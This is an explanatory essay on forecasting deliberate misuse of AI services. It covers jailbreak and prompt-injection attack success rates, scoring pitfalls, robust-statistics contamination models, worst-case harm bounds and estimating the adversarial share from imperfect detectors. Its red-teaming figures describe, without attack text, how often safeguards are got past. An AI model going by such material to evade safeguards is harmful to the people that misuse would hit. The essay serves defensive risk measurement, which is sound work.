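# Modelling deployment risk when a small fraction of users are adversarial

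## What a misuse forecast has to estimate

A misuse forecast estimates how much deliberate harm people will do with an AI model in a given period after its release. Nearly everyone who uses a large AI service wants help with work, study or leisure. A few want help that the developer prohibits, such as working malware or a way to make a chemical weapon, and some of them keep trying after a refusal. The developer must decide which protections to build, and whether to release the model at all, without knowing how many such people there are or what they will manage to get from the model.

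Suppose a developer's testers attack the model and report that 0.2% of their attempts obtained prohibited help. To forecast how many incidents the service will have next month, the developer also has to estimate how many people will try to misuse it, how often and how skilfully they will try, and what a success would allow them to do.

### Safeguards and the rates at which they fail

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent users from getting prohibited help from a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a typical set. The developer trains the model to refuse prohibited requests and uses classifiers, which are separate models that screen text, to block suspicious requests and answers. The developer also bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, checks identities so that banned users cannot easily return, and fixes weaknesses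 as they are reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes similar safeguards on a model with advanced hacking abilities.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests, and other people can reuse it. Developers search for both by red-teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who look for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, and who can tailor their inputs to the system they are testing. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, because testers with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

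Testers usually summarise the results of such a test as the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attempts that obtain prohibited help. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as the share of answers under attack that break the rules, and pairs it with the share that break the rules when testers send the same requests plainly, without an attack. The pairing matters because a model may answer some harmful requests even when they are sent plainly. Real adversaries send plain requests too, so a forecast needs the average success rate over everything they try.

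That average is hard to estimate from published tests, because their results vary widely even for one model. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed templates that disguise a request succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. An automated search that revised its requests based on the model's answers succeeded in 667 of 7,826, or 8.5%. The second rate is fifty times the first, partly because each template attempt was a single request, while each search attempt was a whole campaign towards one harmful goal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes more generally that a measured harm rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model.

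Scoring alone can halve a rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for phrases of refusal, and 50% of the time when another model judged the content of the answers. Errors of this kind weigh most heavily on small rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result of a test as

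measured rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)),

where the true-positive rate is the fraction of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of failures that it wrongly scores as successes. If a judge makes the second mistake once in a thousand answers, it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate. Against a true rate of 20% nobody would notice. Against a measured rate of 0.2%, half of the reported successes would be false.

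### What to count

Much confusion in this field comes from mixing up requests, attempts and accounts. A request is one message to the model, from any user for any purpose. An attempt is a request in which an adversarial account seeks prohibited help, so the same account asking for a dinner recipe doesn't count as an attempt. A developer's logs record accounts, but one person may hold several, and a coordinated group may run hundreds.

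Here, the adversarial share ε is the fraction of accounts that seek prohibited help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, instead tracks actors, which it labels "Generative Threat Groups". They range from suspected state-sponsored groups to politically motivated individuals. A group with 200 accounts counts once in a tally of actors and 200 times in a tally of accounts. Both tallies are valid, but an adversarial share taken from one cannot go into a formula built on the other.

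Researchers use the word "attempt" in several senses. For Clymer and colleagues, a misuse attempt begins when a novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so one such attempt could contain hundreds if each request were counted separately. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a published success rate is often the fraction of harmful goals that attackers reached, with many tries allowed for each goal, and not the fraction of tries that worked.

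The success rate per attempt can be far lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In July 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Opus 5 against attacks in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads while it works. (The attacker here is not the user, so the figures do not transfer directly to jailbreaks.) With one layer of safeguards switched on, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.18% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 4 of the 40 scenarios, or 10%. A forecaster who multiplied the number of attempts by 10% instead of 0.18% would overestimate the number of successes by a factor of more than 50.

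A forecast also has to distinguish successful attempts from incidents. A successful attempt is one answer that contains prohibited help. An incident occurs when an adversarial account obtains enough prohibited help for a given harm. One answer may be enough for a phishing message but is not enough for a weapon, and tests of safeguards against weapons misuse reflect this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave their red team eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" only when one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. A tester who got a single detailed answer had made a successful attempt but had not found a high-risk vulnerability.

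The model's help leads to harm only if the person acts on it competently. The forecast should count only the uplift, which is the increase in harm over what that person could have done without the model. Some test successes correspond to no harm at all. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from a published test set, they judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case.

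### The basic chain

With the units fixed, the forecast is a multiplication:

expected harm = accounts × adversarial share × attempts per adversarial account × success per attempt × harm per success.

The first three factors give the number of attempts, the fourth converts attempts into successes, and the last converts successes into deaths, money or whatever measure of harm the developer has chosen. If a harm requires several successes, the forecast must also convert successes into incidents. Clymer and colleagues' risk model starts from similar quantities but measures attackers' effort in time instead of requests.

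A hypothetical service with invented figures can illustrate the arithmetic. Each month, its 100 million accounts send a total of 10 billion requests.

| Factor | Invented service, one month | How a developer learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100 million | Counts them in its logs |
| Adversarial share (ε) | 0.01%, or 10,000 accounts | Infers it from the accounts it catches |
| Attempts per adversarial account | 50, or 500,000 in all | Counts them for accounts it catches, infers them for the rest |
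| Success per attempt | 0.2% on average | Measures it in tests, infers it for real attackers |
| Harm per success | Left open | Relies on expert judgement and past cases |

Only the top row is a direct measurement. The adversarial share is the weakest of the other estimates, because adversarial users do not identify themselves and there is little public evidence of how common they are. Anthropic describes the cases in its threat report as notable and novel, not typical, so dividing their number by the number of accounts would not give the share. Kaur calls the base rates for the gravest kinds of misuse contested and largely unmeasured.

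Because the forecast multiplies its factors, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. If the true share in the invented service were 0.1%, the forecast would be ten times too low, however carefully the red team had measured the success rate. If two factors could each be ten times too high or too low, the forecast could be up to a hundred times too high or too low. Extra effort on the best-known factor therefore improves the forecast very little.

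The factors also depend on one another. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts that it assesses as higher risk and refuses them a broader range of help, so an account's chance of success may fall as it makes more suspicious requests. But the accounts that make the most attempts may also belong to more skilled attackers, who succeed more often. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 adversarial accounts belong to capable and determined attackers who make half of all attempts, 2,500 each, and succeed 0.36% of the time. The other 9,900 make about 25 attempts each and succeed 0.04% of the time. The first group obtains 900 successes and the second 100, so the average rate over all attempts is 0.2%, as in the table. A developer that averaged over accounts would instead get 0.0432%, multiply it by 500,000 attempts and forecast 216 successes instead of 1,000. The chain works with averages only if each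 one is weighted correctly, and the success rate has to be weighted by the number of attempts. Harm per success raises the same difficulty, since a capable group may do far more harm with one answer than a curious teenager would.

### Two denominators

Now the red team's 0.2% can meet the service's traffic. Multiplying it by all 10 billion requests gives 20 million successes. That answer is impossible, because adversarial accounts make only 500,000 attempts in the month and 20 million of them cannot succeed. The red team measured how often an attempt succeeds, and attempts are 0.005% of requests. The correct calculation is

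500,000 attempts × 0.2% = 1,000 successes,

or one in every 10 million requests. If one success is enough for the harm in question, the forecast is 1,000 incidents. The wrong denominator inflates it 20,000 times, which is the ratio of requests to attempts.

The share of interactions that are misuse attempts is easy to overlook when the calculation isn't written out. Franco infers a steady stream of harmful outputs from success rates measured only on harmful requests and a deployment with "millions of interactions per day." Such a stream may exist, since anyone willing to persist can add to it, but its size depends on how many of those interactions are misuse attempts, which a red-team study cannot measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from small tests to deployment scale and explicitly makes the assumption this requires, that test and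 deployment queries come from the same distribution.

The smaller figure, one failure in 10 million requests, can also mislead, because it is low mainly due to how few users attempt misuse. If benign traffic doubled, it would fall to about one in 20 million, even though the same 1,000 attempts would still succeed. A developer should track successes per attempt to see whether its safeguards are improving, and the total number of successes to estimate how much harm to expect.

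Some published rates don't give the number of incidents even when multiplied by the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 red-team attempts. At that rate, the invented service's 500,000 monthly attempts would turn up two or three vulnerabilities. Each would be a method the finder could reuse or share, so the number of incidents would depend on how far the method spread before the developer fixed the vulnerability.

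### What the 1,000 takes for granted

The calculation for the invented service assumes a known adversarial share of 0.01%. A real developer has to estimate the share from the accounts its detectors flag, which include some benign users who asked an odd question and leave out the adversarial accounts the detectors miss.

It also treats attempts as independent, so that one attacker's success has no bearing on another's. The average of 1,000 holds without this assumption, provided that 0.2% is the average rate, but expecting any particular month to come close to 1,000 depends on it. If attempts are independent, the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of months. If a universal jailbreak appears on a public forum in one month and in no other, thousands of accounts may succeed that month, and the other months will fall well below the average.

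Finally, the calculation assumes that attackers make their 50 attempts at a fixed success rate, whatever the developer does. Clymer and colleagues expect the effectiveness of safeguards to change after release as the pool of adversaries grows, so their hypothetical developer keeps testing. Bans affect both how attackers behave and how many accounts they use. If the developer banned all 10,000 adversarial accounts halfway through the month and every owner came back under a new name, the logs would show 20,000 adversarial accounts for the same 10,000 people.

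## Contamination models and breakdown points

Since the 1960s, statisticians have worked on a problem much like forecasting misuse. Most of their data come from a source they understand, and a small, unknown part, called contamination, could come from anywhere. They have worked out exact limits on how far a few bad values can move an estimate. But they aimed to keep contamination out of the estimate, whereas a misuse forecast has to measure the harm it does, so some of their best tools give badly wrong answers here.

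### Huber's model

Peter Huber set out the basic model in 1964, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992). Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits him with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid. In symbols,

P = (1 − ε)P0 + εQ.

P is the distribution of the observed data. P0 is the distribution of the good data, whose general shape the statistician assumes, for example a normal curve with an unknown centre. Q is the distribution of the contamination, which Huber allowed to take any form. Each data point independently comes from Q with probability ε and from P0 otherwise, and the statistician cannot observe which of the two it came from.

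In the invented service, each data point is an account, which the developer might describe by the requests it sends in a month or by the harm it causes. P0 describes benign accounts, Q describes adversarial ones, and ε is 0.0001. An arbitrary Q suits the problem because the developer knows little about its adversaries, who may send one request or ten thousand.

The service's ε is far smaller than the values statisticians usually consider. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) quotes a textbook estimate that gross errors typically make up 1–10% of routine data, which is 100 to 1,000 times the service's share. Whether such a small share matters depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

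### Means and medians

Suppose five accounts send 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 requests a day. The mean and the median are both 10. If the last account sends 1,000 requests instead of 12, the mean jumps to about 208, and if it sends a million, the mean passes 200,000. The median stays at 10 in both cases.

In Huber's contamination model, a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution. If the good data have mean μ0 and the contamination has mean μQ, the overall mean is (1 − ε)μ0 + εμQ. Since μQ can take any value, the overall mean can be arbitrarily far from μ0, however small ε is.

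To find the worst error of the median, take good data that follow a normal curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. Contamination does most damage when it all lies on one side, say far to the right. The median is the point b with half of all data below it, and in this worst case only good data lie below it. So

(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, which gives b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ(b) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below b, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. At ε = 10% the worst error is about 0.14 standard deviations. It makes no difference whether the bad values lie ten standard deviations away or ten million. The error grows to 0.43 at ε = 25% and to about 2.1 at 49%, and it has no limit at 50%.

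*Short course on robust statistics* (2025) proves that no other estimator does better in the worst case, provided it moves with the data, so that adding 5 to each value adds 5 to the answer. Two contaminated distributions can have the same shape, with one lying 2b to the right of the other, even though the good data in both have the same centre. An estimator that moves with the data must give answers 2b apart for the two, so at least one answer is wrong by b or more.

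The median resists contamination but is less precise than the mean on clean normal data. Its variance there is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so a statistician needs 57% more data for the same precision. Huber's estimator is a compromise that treats values near the centre as the mean does and limits the influence of values beyond a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on how much contamination the statistician expects, and for ε = 10% it is about 1.14 standard deviations. A value a thousand standard deviations out then has no more influence than one at the cut-off.

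### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to work Frank Hampel published in 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite samples to David Donoho and Huber in 1983. That version is the smallest number of observations someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far, divided by the total number of observations.

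Replacing a single value can move the mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Moving the median of 11 values arbitrarily far takes six replacements, and in large samples the median's breakdown point is one half. A trimmed mean, which drops a fraction α of the values at each end and averages the rest, has a breakdown point of α.

If an estimate of a centre shifts by the same amount as the data, its breakdown point is at most one half. Once bad values make up half the sample, they can look like a second population as large as the real one, and there is no way to tell from the data which is real. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) notes that past this point a unique answer is impossible, and that a natural alternative is list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm returns a short list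 of candidates.

An estimator with a high breakdown point in textbooks can have a low one on data with many tied values. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 values, five of them equal to 1.3, and measure its spread by the median distance from the median. Changing a single value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes six values identical and the estimated spread zero, which counts as breakdown for a measure of spread. Many statisticians expect this measure to survive the replacement of nearly half the sample. Usage logs contain many such ties because many accounts send no requests on any given day.

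### Adversaries who see the data first

In Huber's model, the bad values do not depend on which good values are in the sample, but a real adversary may know something about those good values. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) therefore uses a "strong contamination model". First, n good data points are drawn. The adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with any values it likes. The statistician then sees the resulting sample.

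*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that a Huber adversary can only add points. On an AI service, adding a point corresponds to opening a new account, and replacing one corresponds to hijacking a benign user's account. A hijacker who had seen the developer's logs could choose the accounts whose behaviour the developer uses to define normal activity. The bad values would then depend on the good ones, so the sample would no longer consist of independent draws. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that a strong adversary can imitate Huber's blind one almost exactly, so a method proved safe against the strong adversary is also safe against the blind one.

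*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) compares adversaries who see the sample, whom researchers in this field call "adaptive", with "oblivious" ones who do not, and finds a sharp separation between them in testing hypotheses about a mean. "Adaptive" here does not refer to changing methods after a ban, which is the kind of adaptation that matters most to a misuse forecast.

More data cannot remove the error that contamination causes. Diakonikolas and Kane show that for normal data the unavoidable error is of the order of ε standard deviations, even with an infinite sample and Huber's weaker adversary. They take two normal distributions whose means differ by about ε and add different contamination to each so that the resulting mixtures are identical, which means nobody who sees only the mixture can tell which mean is right.

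The problem gets harder when each data point has many measurements, such as an account's hours of use, topics and message lengths. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that outliers can then shift the mean substantially even though none of them looks unusual by itself. Taking the median of each measurement separately may leave an error of the order of ε√d, where d is the number of measurements. With 1% contamination and 10,000 measurements, that is about one standard deviation, compared with a hundredth of one for a single measurement. Their survey describes the first practical algorithms whose error depends on ε and not on d.

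### Contaminated beliefs

Statisticians also apply Huber's formula to opinions. In Bayesian statistics an analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she believes before seeing the data, and updates it as data arrive. Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines his subject as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. One such input is the prior itself. Sivaganesan and Berger replace a single prior π0 with the whole class

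π = (1 − δ)π0 + δq,

where q may be any distribution in an allowed set, and then work out the range of answers that the class permits. (They write ε where the formula here has δ, which avoids confusion with the adversarial share.) The weight δ measures how far the analyst distrusts the original prior. It has nothing to do with how many accounts are adversarial.

The highest expected adversarial share depends heavily on which distributions q is allowed to be. Suppose experts give the developer a prior for the adversarial share with an average of 0.01%, and the developer puts a weight of 5% on their being wrong. If q can be any distribution, it could put all its probability on every account being adversarial, and the expected share could be as high as 5.01%, or about five million accounts. If the developer can rule out shares above 1%, the highest expected share is about 0.06%, or 60,000 accounts.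 Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, reports that the class of all distributions seldom gives useful conclusions, and that analysts narrow it by requiring, for instance, that q have a single peak.

### When the contamination is what matters

Robust statisticians want to recover P0 and, as Diakonikolas and Kane put it, "only want to fit the uncorrupted data". A good method therefore removes the contaminated part or limits its influence. In a misuse forecast, however, the contaminated part accounts for most of the deliberate harm.

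Medians and trimmed means suit some of a developer's questions very well. For example, a developer may want to know how many requests a typical customer sends, to set a usage limit or to describe normal behaviour to a detector. A few thousand automated accounts should not distort that answer. If 0.01% of users are adversarial and the data are roughly normal, the median's worst error is about 1/8,000 of a standard deviation.

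The same methods fail when used to estimate harm. Suppose that 1,000 of the service's 100 million accounts each cause $5,000 of harm in a month and the rest cause none. The total is $5 million, or $0.05 per account. The median is zero. A mean that trims 1% from each end is also zero, because it drops the million most harmful accounts, including all 1,000 that caused any harm. Resistance to outliers is a defect here because the outliers cause all the harm. If a single account caused $1 billion of harm, the average should rise by $10.

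The plain mean is therefore the right quantity to estimate, since multiplying it by the number of accounts gives the total harm. But it is hard to estimate from a sample. If the developer investigated 10,000 accounts at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding none of the 1,000 harmful ones, and would then estimate the harm as zero. If it found one, it would estimate $0.50 per account, ten times the true mean.

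### A worst-case bound and a critical share

When a developer cannot estimate the average harm well, it can still limit how large that average could be. Let h0 be the average monthly harm from a benign account, for instance through honest mistakes, and let hQ be the average from an adversarial one. Then

average harm per account = (1 − ε)h0 + εhQ.

The developer doesn't know hQ. But if no account can cause more than hmax in a month, then hQ cannot exceed hmax either, and

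average harm per account ≤ (1 − ε)h0 + εhmax.

The bound holds whatever the adversarial accounts do, as long as each stays under the cap. Without a cap there is no bound, for the same reason that the mean has a breakdown point of zero. A developer that knows only an upper limit on ε can use that limit in the formula, because the bound rises with ε whenever hmax is larger than h0.

Now suppose the developer has decided that average harm must not exceed a limit T. Setting the bound equal to T and solving for ε gives the critical share:

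ε* = (T − h0)/(hmax − h0).

If the adversarial share is below ε*, average harm stays within the limit even if every adversarial account causes as much harm as it can. Above ε*, the developer has no such guarantee, although actual harm may still be low.

This definition adapts the standard breakdown point. ε* concerns real harm that crosses a finite threshold, whereas the standard version concerns an estimate that bad data can push without limit. The closest published work is *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026), which calculates the fraction of a dataset that someone would have to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. It also calculates the largest shift that a given number of changed values can cause, much as the harm bound gives the largest average harm for a given share of adversarial users. Both calculations measure movement in an estimate, however, and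 not in the quantity being estimated.

For the invented service, let T be $0.05 per account a month, or $5 million in total, and let h0 be $0.01. If one account can cause up to $10,000 of harm, then

ε* = (0.05 − 0.01)/(10,000 − 0.01) ≈ 0.000004,

or about 4 accounts per million. On a service with 100 million accounts that is 400 accounts, and the service has 10,000 adversarial ones. Lower caps give very different results:

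| Most harm one account can do in a month | Critical share ε* | Accounts at that share | Worst-case average at the service's 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.0004% | 400 | $1.01 |
| $1,000 | 0.004% | 4,000 | $0.11 |
| $400 | 0.01% | 10,000 | $0.05 |
| $100 | 0.04% | 40,000 | $0.02 |

If the adversarial share is what the developer assumes, a cap of about $400 just meets the limit. With a cap of $100, the share could be four times as large and the average would still stay within the limit.

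The formula also assumes that total harm is the sum of the harms done through each account. If an attacker has 200 accounts and each can do $100 of damage, the formula accounts for all $20,000. It fails if the attacker can collect a harmless piece of information from each account and combine the pieces to do far more than $20,000 of damage. Developers also cannot cap every kind of harm by restricting use. Limiting how many emails an account's automated agent may send will restrain a fraudster, but if a few answers could help someone build a weapon that kills thousands, no plausible usage limit brings hmax down to $100.

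### Are such bounds too loose?

A developer may object that the worst case is too unlikely to guide a decision. At a cap of $10,000, the bound is $101 million of harm a month, but harm can reach that level only if all 10,000 adversarial accounts do the maximum damage. The expected number of successes is about 1,000 a month, so at least 9,000 of those accounts should have no success. Statisticians make a similar complaint about their own worst cases. Ke and Avella Medina call the classical breakdown point "very pessimistic", and Horowitz and Manski argue that robust analysis is more conservative than necessary because it guards against outcomes that the data would rule out once collected.

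Horowitz and Manski also show that bounds can be informative. In their data on US household incomes for 1989, up to 12.1% of households had not given complete answers, and the Census Bureau had filled the gaps with estimates. The published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. The true figure had to lie between 44.8% and 58.6% if non-response was unrelated to income, or between 39.4% and 63.6% if non-response could depend on income in any way. In *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), the published version of their study, they make the same case for reporting bounds on quantities that the data cannot determine.

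Their bounds stay fairly narrow, despite far more contamination than the service has, because each household can add at most one to the count of households below $30,000. The harm bound is wide because one account can add $10,000 of harm. Almost all of its width comes from the product εhmax, so halving the adversarial share ε narrows it about as much as halving the cap hmax. But the developer can only infer the share, while it can directly limit how much money an account's agent may move or how many messages it may send before a person checks. With a cap of $10,000, eliminating all accidental harm from benign accounts would lower the worst case only from $1.01 to $1.00.

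The developer could tighten the bound using what it knows about success rates. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 adversarial accounts succeed and the rest do no harm, the worst case at a $10,000 cap drops from $1.01 to $0.11 per account, and the cap needed to meet the limit rises from $400 to $4,000. The higher cap would be a large benefit to customers who have legitimate reasons to exceed $400. However, the tighter bound would fail in a month when someone published a universal jailbreak and most of the adversarial accounts succeeded. The choice between the two caps depends on how far the developer trusts the success rate to stay low in a bad month, and the looser bound is the safer basis for harms that the developer could not repair afterwards.

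### Why mixed data do not reveal the adversarial share

To compare its situation with ε*, the developer needs ε, and it might hope to read ε off its logs. It cannot do so without further assumptions, even with perfect records of every account. The reason is a piece of algebra that *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) sets out for mixtures in general. In the notation used here, for any extra share δ up to 1 − ε,

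(1 − ε)P0 + εQ = (1 − ε − δ)P0 + (ε + δ)Q′, where Q′ = (εQ + δP0)/(ε + δ).

The two sides describe exactly the same data with different adversarial shares. Some accounts that are benign on the left are adversarial on the right but behave just like benign ones. The invented service's logs are equally consistent with 10,000 adversarial accounts and with 100,000 adversarial accounts, 90% of which look like everyone else's in the logs.

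This ambiguity would matter less if the logs recorded harm, because the total harm would be the same under either description. But the logs record only requests and answers, and someone whose requests look ordinary may use the answers to defraud people.

Knowing P0 exactly would let the developer calculate only a minimum for ε. Suppose 0.01% of accounts are adversarial, and the developer knows that 1% of benign accounts ask about some sensitive subject in a month. If all adversarial accounts ask about it too, 1.0099% of all accounts will ask, and the developer can calculate the adversarial share correctly. If only half of them ask, the figure is 1.0049%, and the smallest share that fits the data is about 0.005%, half the true share, because the adversarial accounts that don't ask look benign.

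*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives the general rule. The largest possible benign share is the minimum, over all kinds of behaviour, of the ratio of a behaviour's frequency among all accounts to its frequency among benign ones. This equals the true benign share only under irreducibility, the condition that no portion of Q looks exactly like P0. Adversaries who also use their accounts for homework and recipes are likely to violate this condition. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) considers a known background mixed with an unknown signal, and redefines the signal's share as a quantity that the data do determine, which may be smaller than the true share.

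In practice the developer does not know P0 exactly either, and when the adversarial share is this low, a small error in P0 can change the estimate greatly. Suppose 1.0099% of all accounts ask about the sensitive subject. If the benign rate is 1%, the minimum adversarial share is 0.01%. If the benign rate is 0.9%, the minimum is eleven times as high, at 0.11%, or about 110,000 accounts. If the benign rate is 1.0099%, the minimum is zero.

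Horowitz and Manski reach a similar conclusion. An analyst who knows only an upper limit on the share of bad data can never rule out that none of the data is bad, and they argue that all robust estimation implicitly relies on such a limit. A developer has to get extra information from outside the mixture, for example by investigating some accounts closely enough to learn which are adversarial, and then measuring how often a detector flags each kind.

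## Estimating the adversarial share from an imperfect detector

A detector, a program that flags suspicious accounts, can supply the information the logs lack. A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the number of flags for missed adversaries and wrongly flagged benign accounts. But when adversaries are as rare as one account in 10,000, the correction works only if the developer knows the error rate on benign accounts extremely well.

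### Why most flags are wrong

Sensitivity is the fraction of adversarial accounts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of benign accounts that it flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged accounts that are adversarial. Bayes' rule connects them:

precision = (sensitivity × ε) / (sensitivity × ε + false-positive rate × (1 − ε)).

Suppose the invented service has a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 adversarial accounts and 99,990 of the 99.99 million benign ones. Precision is therefore 9,500 out of 109,490, or 8.7%, so roughly ten of every eleven flagged accounts are benign.

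The flags are still informative. An account picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being adversarial, and a flagged account is almost 900 times as likely to be. But a developer that banned every flagged account would ban 100,000 innocent customers along with 9,500 adversaries. Better sensitivity would hardly improve precision, which would be only 9.1% even if the detector caught all 10,000 adversaries. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 49%.

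Researchers in computer security studied this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the figure is still 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

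These base rates were assumptions, because Axelsson could find few figures on real intrusions. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. When Axelsson compared published test results with the requirement of one false alarm in 100,000, a few detectors came close and several missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand.

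Base rates this low occur in payment fraud. In France, fraud made up 0.047% of the value of card transactions in 2025, the lowest share on record, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments made in 2024 with cards from the European Economic Area were fraudulent. That is 0.015% of payments, close to the invented service's 0.01% of accounts. Fraud made up a larger share of the payments' value, 0.033%, because the average fraudulent payment was about twice as large as the average payment.

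A single average can hide large differences between groups. The EBA puts the fraudulent share at 0.068% of remote card payments and 0.003% of those made in person. A detector with the invented service's error rates would have a precision of 39% on remote payments and about 3% on in-person ones. An AI developer could likewise get higher precision from a detector by running it on a group of accounts in which misuse is more common, if the developer can identify such a group.

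Banks know their fraud rates fairly well because cardholders report charges they did not make. An AI developer rarely gets such reports, since victims seldom know which model an attacker used, so it must estimate the adversarial share from its detector's flags.

### From the flagged share to the adversarial share

The simplest estimate treats every flag as correct. In the invented service that gives 0.109%, eleven times the true share. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment that epidemiologists still use. Flags come from both adversarial and benign accounts, just as an imperfect judge's reported successes come from both real successes and failures. Solving the earlier formula for such a judge for the true share gives

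ε = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. For the invented service, the flagged share is 0.10949% and the specificity is 99.9%. The top of the fraction is 0.00949% and the bottom is 0.949, so the estimate is 0.01%, which is correct.

The formula subtracts the flags that benign accounts should produce and scales up what remains to allow for missed adversaries. Here it subtracts 0.1% from 0.10949%. Because these numbers are nearly equal, a small error in either becomes a large relative error in the difference. Suppose the developer believes the false-positive rate is 0.1% when it is really 0.105%, a difference of one benign account in 20,000. The detector then flags about 114,500 accounts, roughly 5,000 more than before. The developer attributes the extra flags to adversaries and estimates a share of 0.015%,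 or about 15,300 accounts, which is about 50% too high.

If the true false-positive rate is 0.095%, the estimate falls to 0.0047%, and at 0.09% it falls below zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible estimate like this means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed flags at any true share. The developer can at least see that a negative estimate is wrong, but would have no such warning with an estimate of 0.015%, which looks reasonable.

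Errors in sensitivity affect the estimate much less. If the detector catches 85% of adversarial accounts and the developer believes it catches 95%, the estimate drops by about a tenth, from 0.01% to 0.0089%. An error of only 0.005 percentage points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by half, because that rate applies to almost 100 million accounts, while sensitivity applies to 10,000. An error in the false-positive rate passes almost unchanged into the estimated share, so to measure a share of 0.01%, the developer must know that rate to within much less than 0.01 percentage points.

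The same difficulty affects any automated count of rare events. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model respond to real past conversations and used software to grade the results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that the software would mark about 8.6 per 100,000 conversation turns as breaking OpenAI's harassment policy, but cautions that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

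### Putting an interval around the estimate

Developers have to measure a detector's error rates on accounts whose nature they already know, and those samples are limited. If m accounts are known to be adversarial and r to be benign, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + s(1 − s)ε²/m + c(1 − c)(1 − ε)²/r ] / (s + c − 1)²,

where f is the flagged share among the service's n accounts, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. Edwards and colleagues take this formula from Rogan and Gladen's original paper. The first term reflects chance in the number of flags, the second the uncertainty in sensitivity, and the third the uncertainty in specificity.

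Suppose the developer tests its detector on 1,000 known adversarial accounts and a million known benign ones. The square root of each term, taken alone, gives the standard error it contributes. The first contributes about 350 accounts, the second about 70 and the third about 3,300. The uncertainty therefore comes almost entirely from specificity, and the width of the interval depends on how many benign accounts the developer has checked:

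| Known benign accounts | Expected false positives among them | 95% interval for the number of adversarial accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Below zero to 31,000 |
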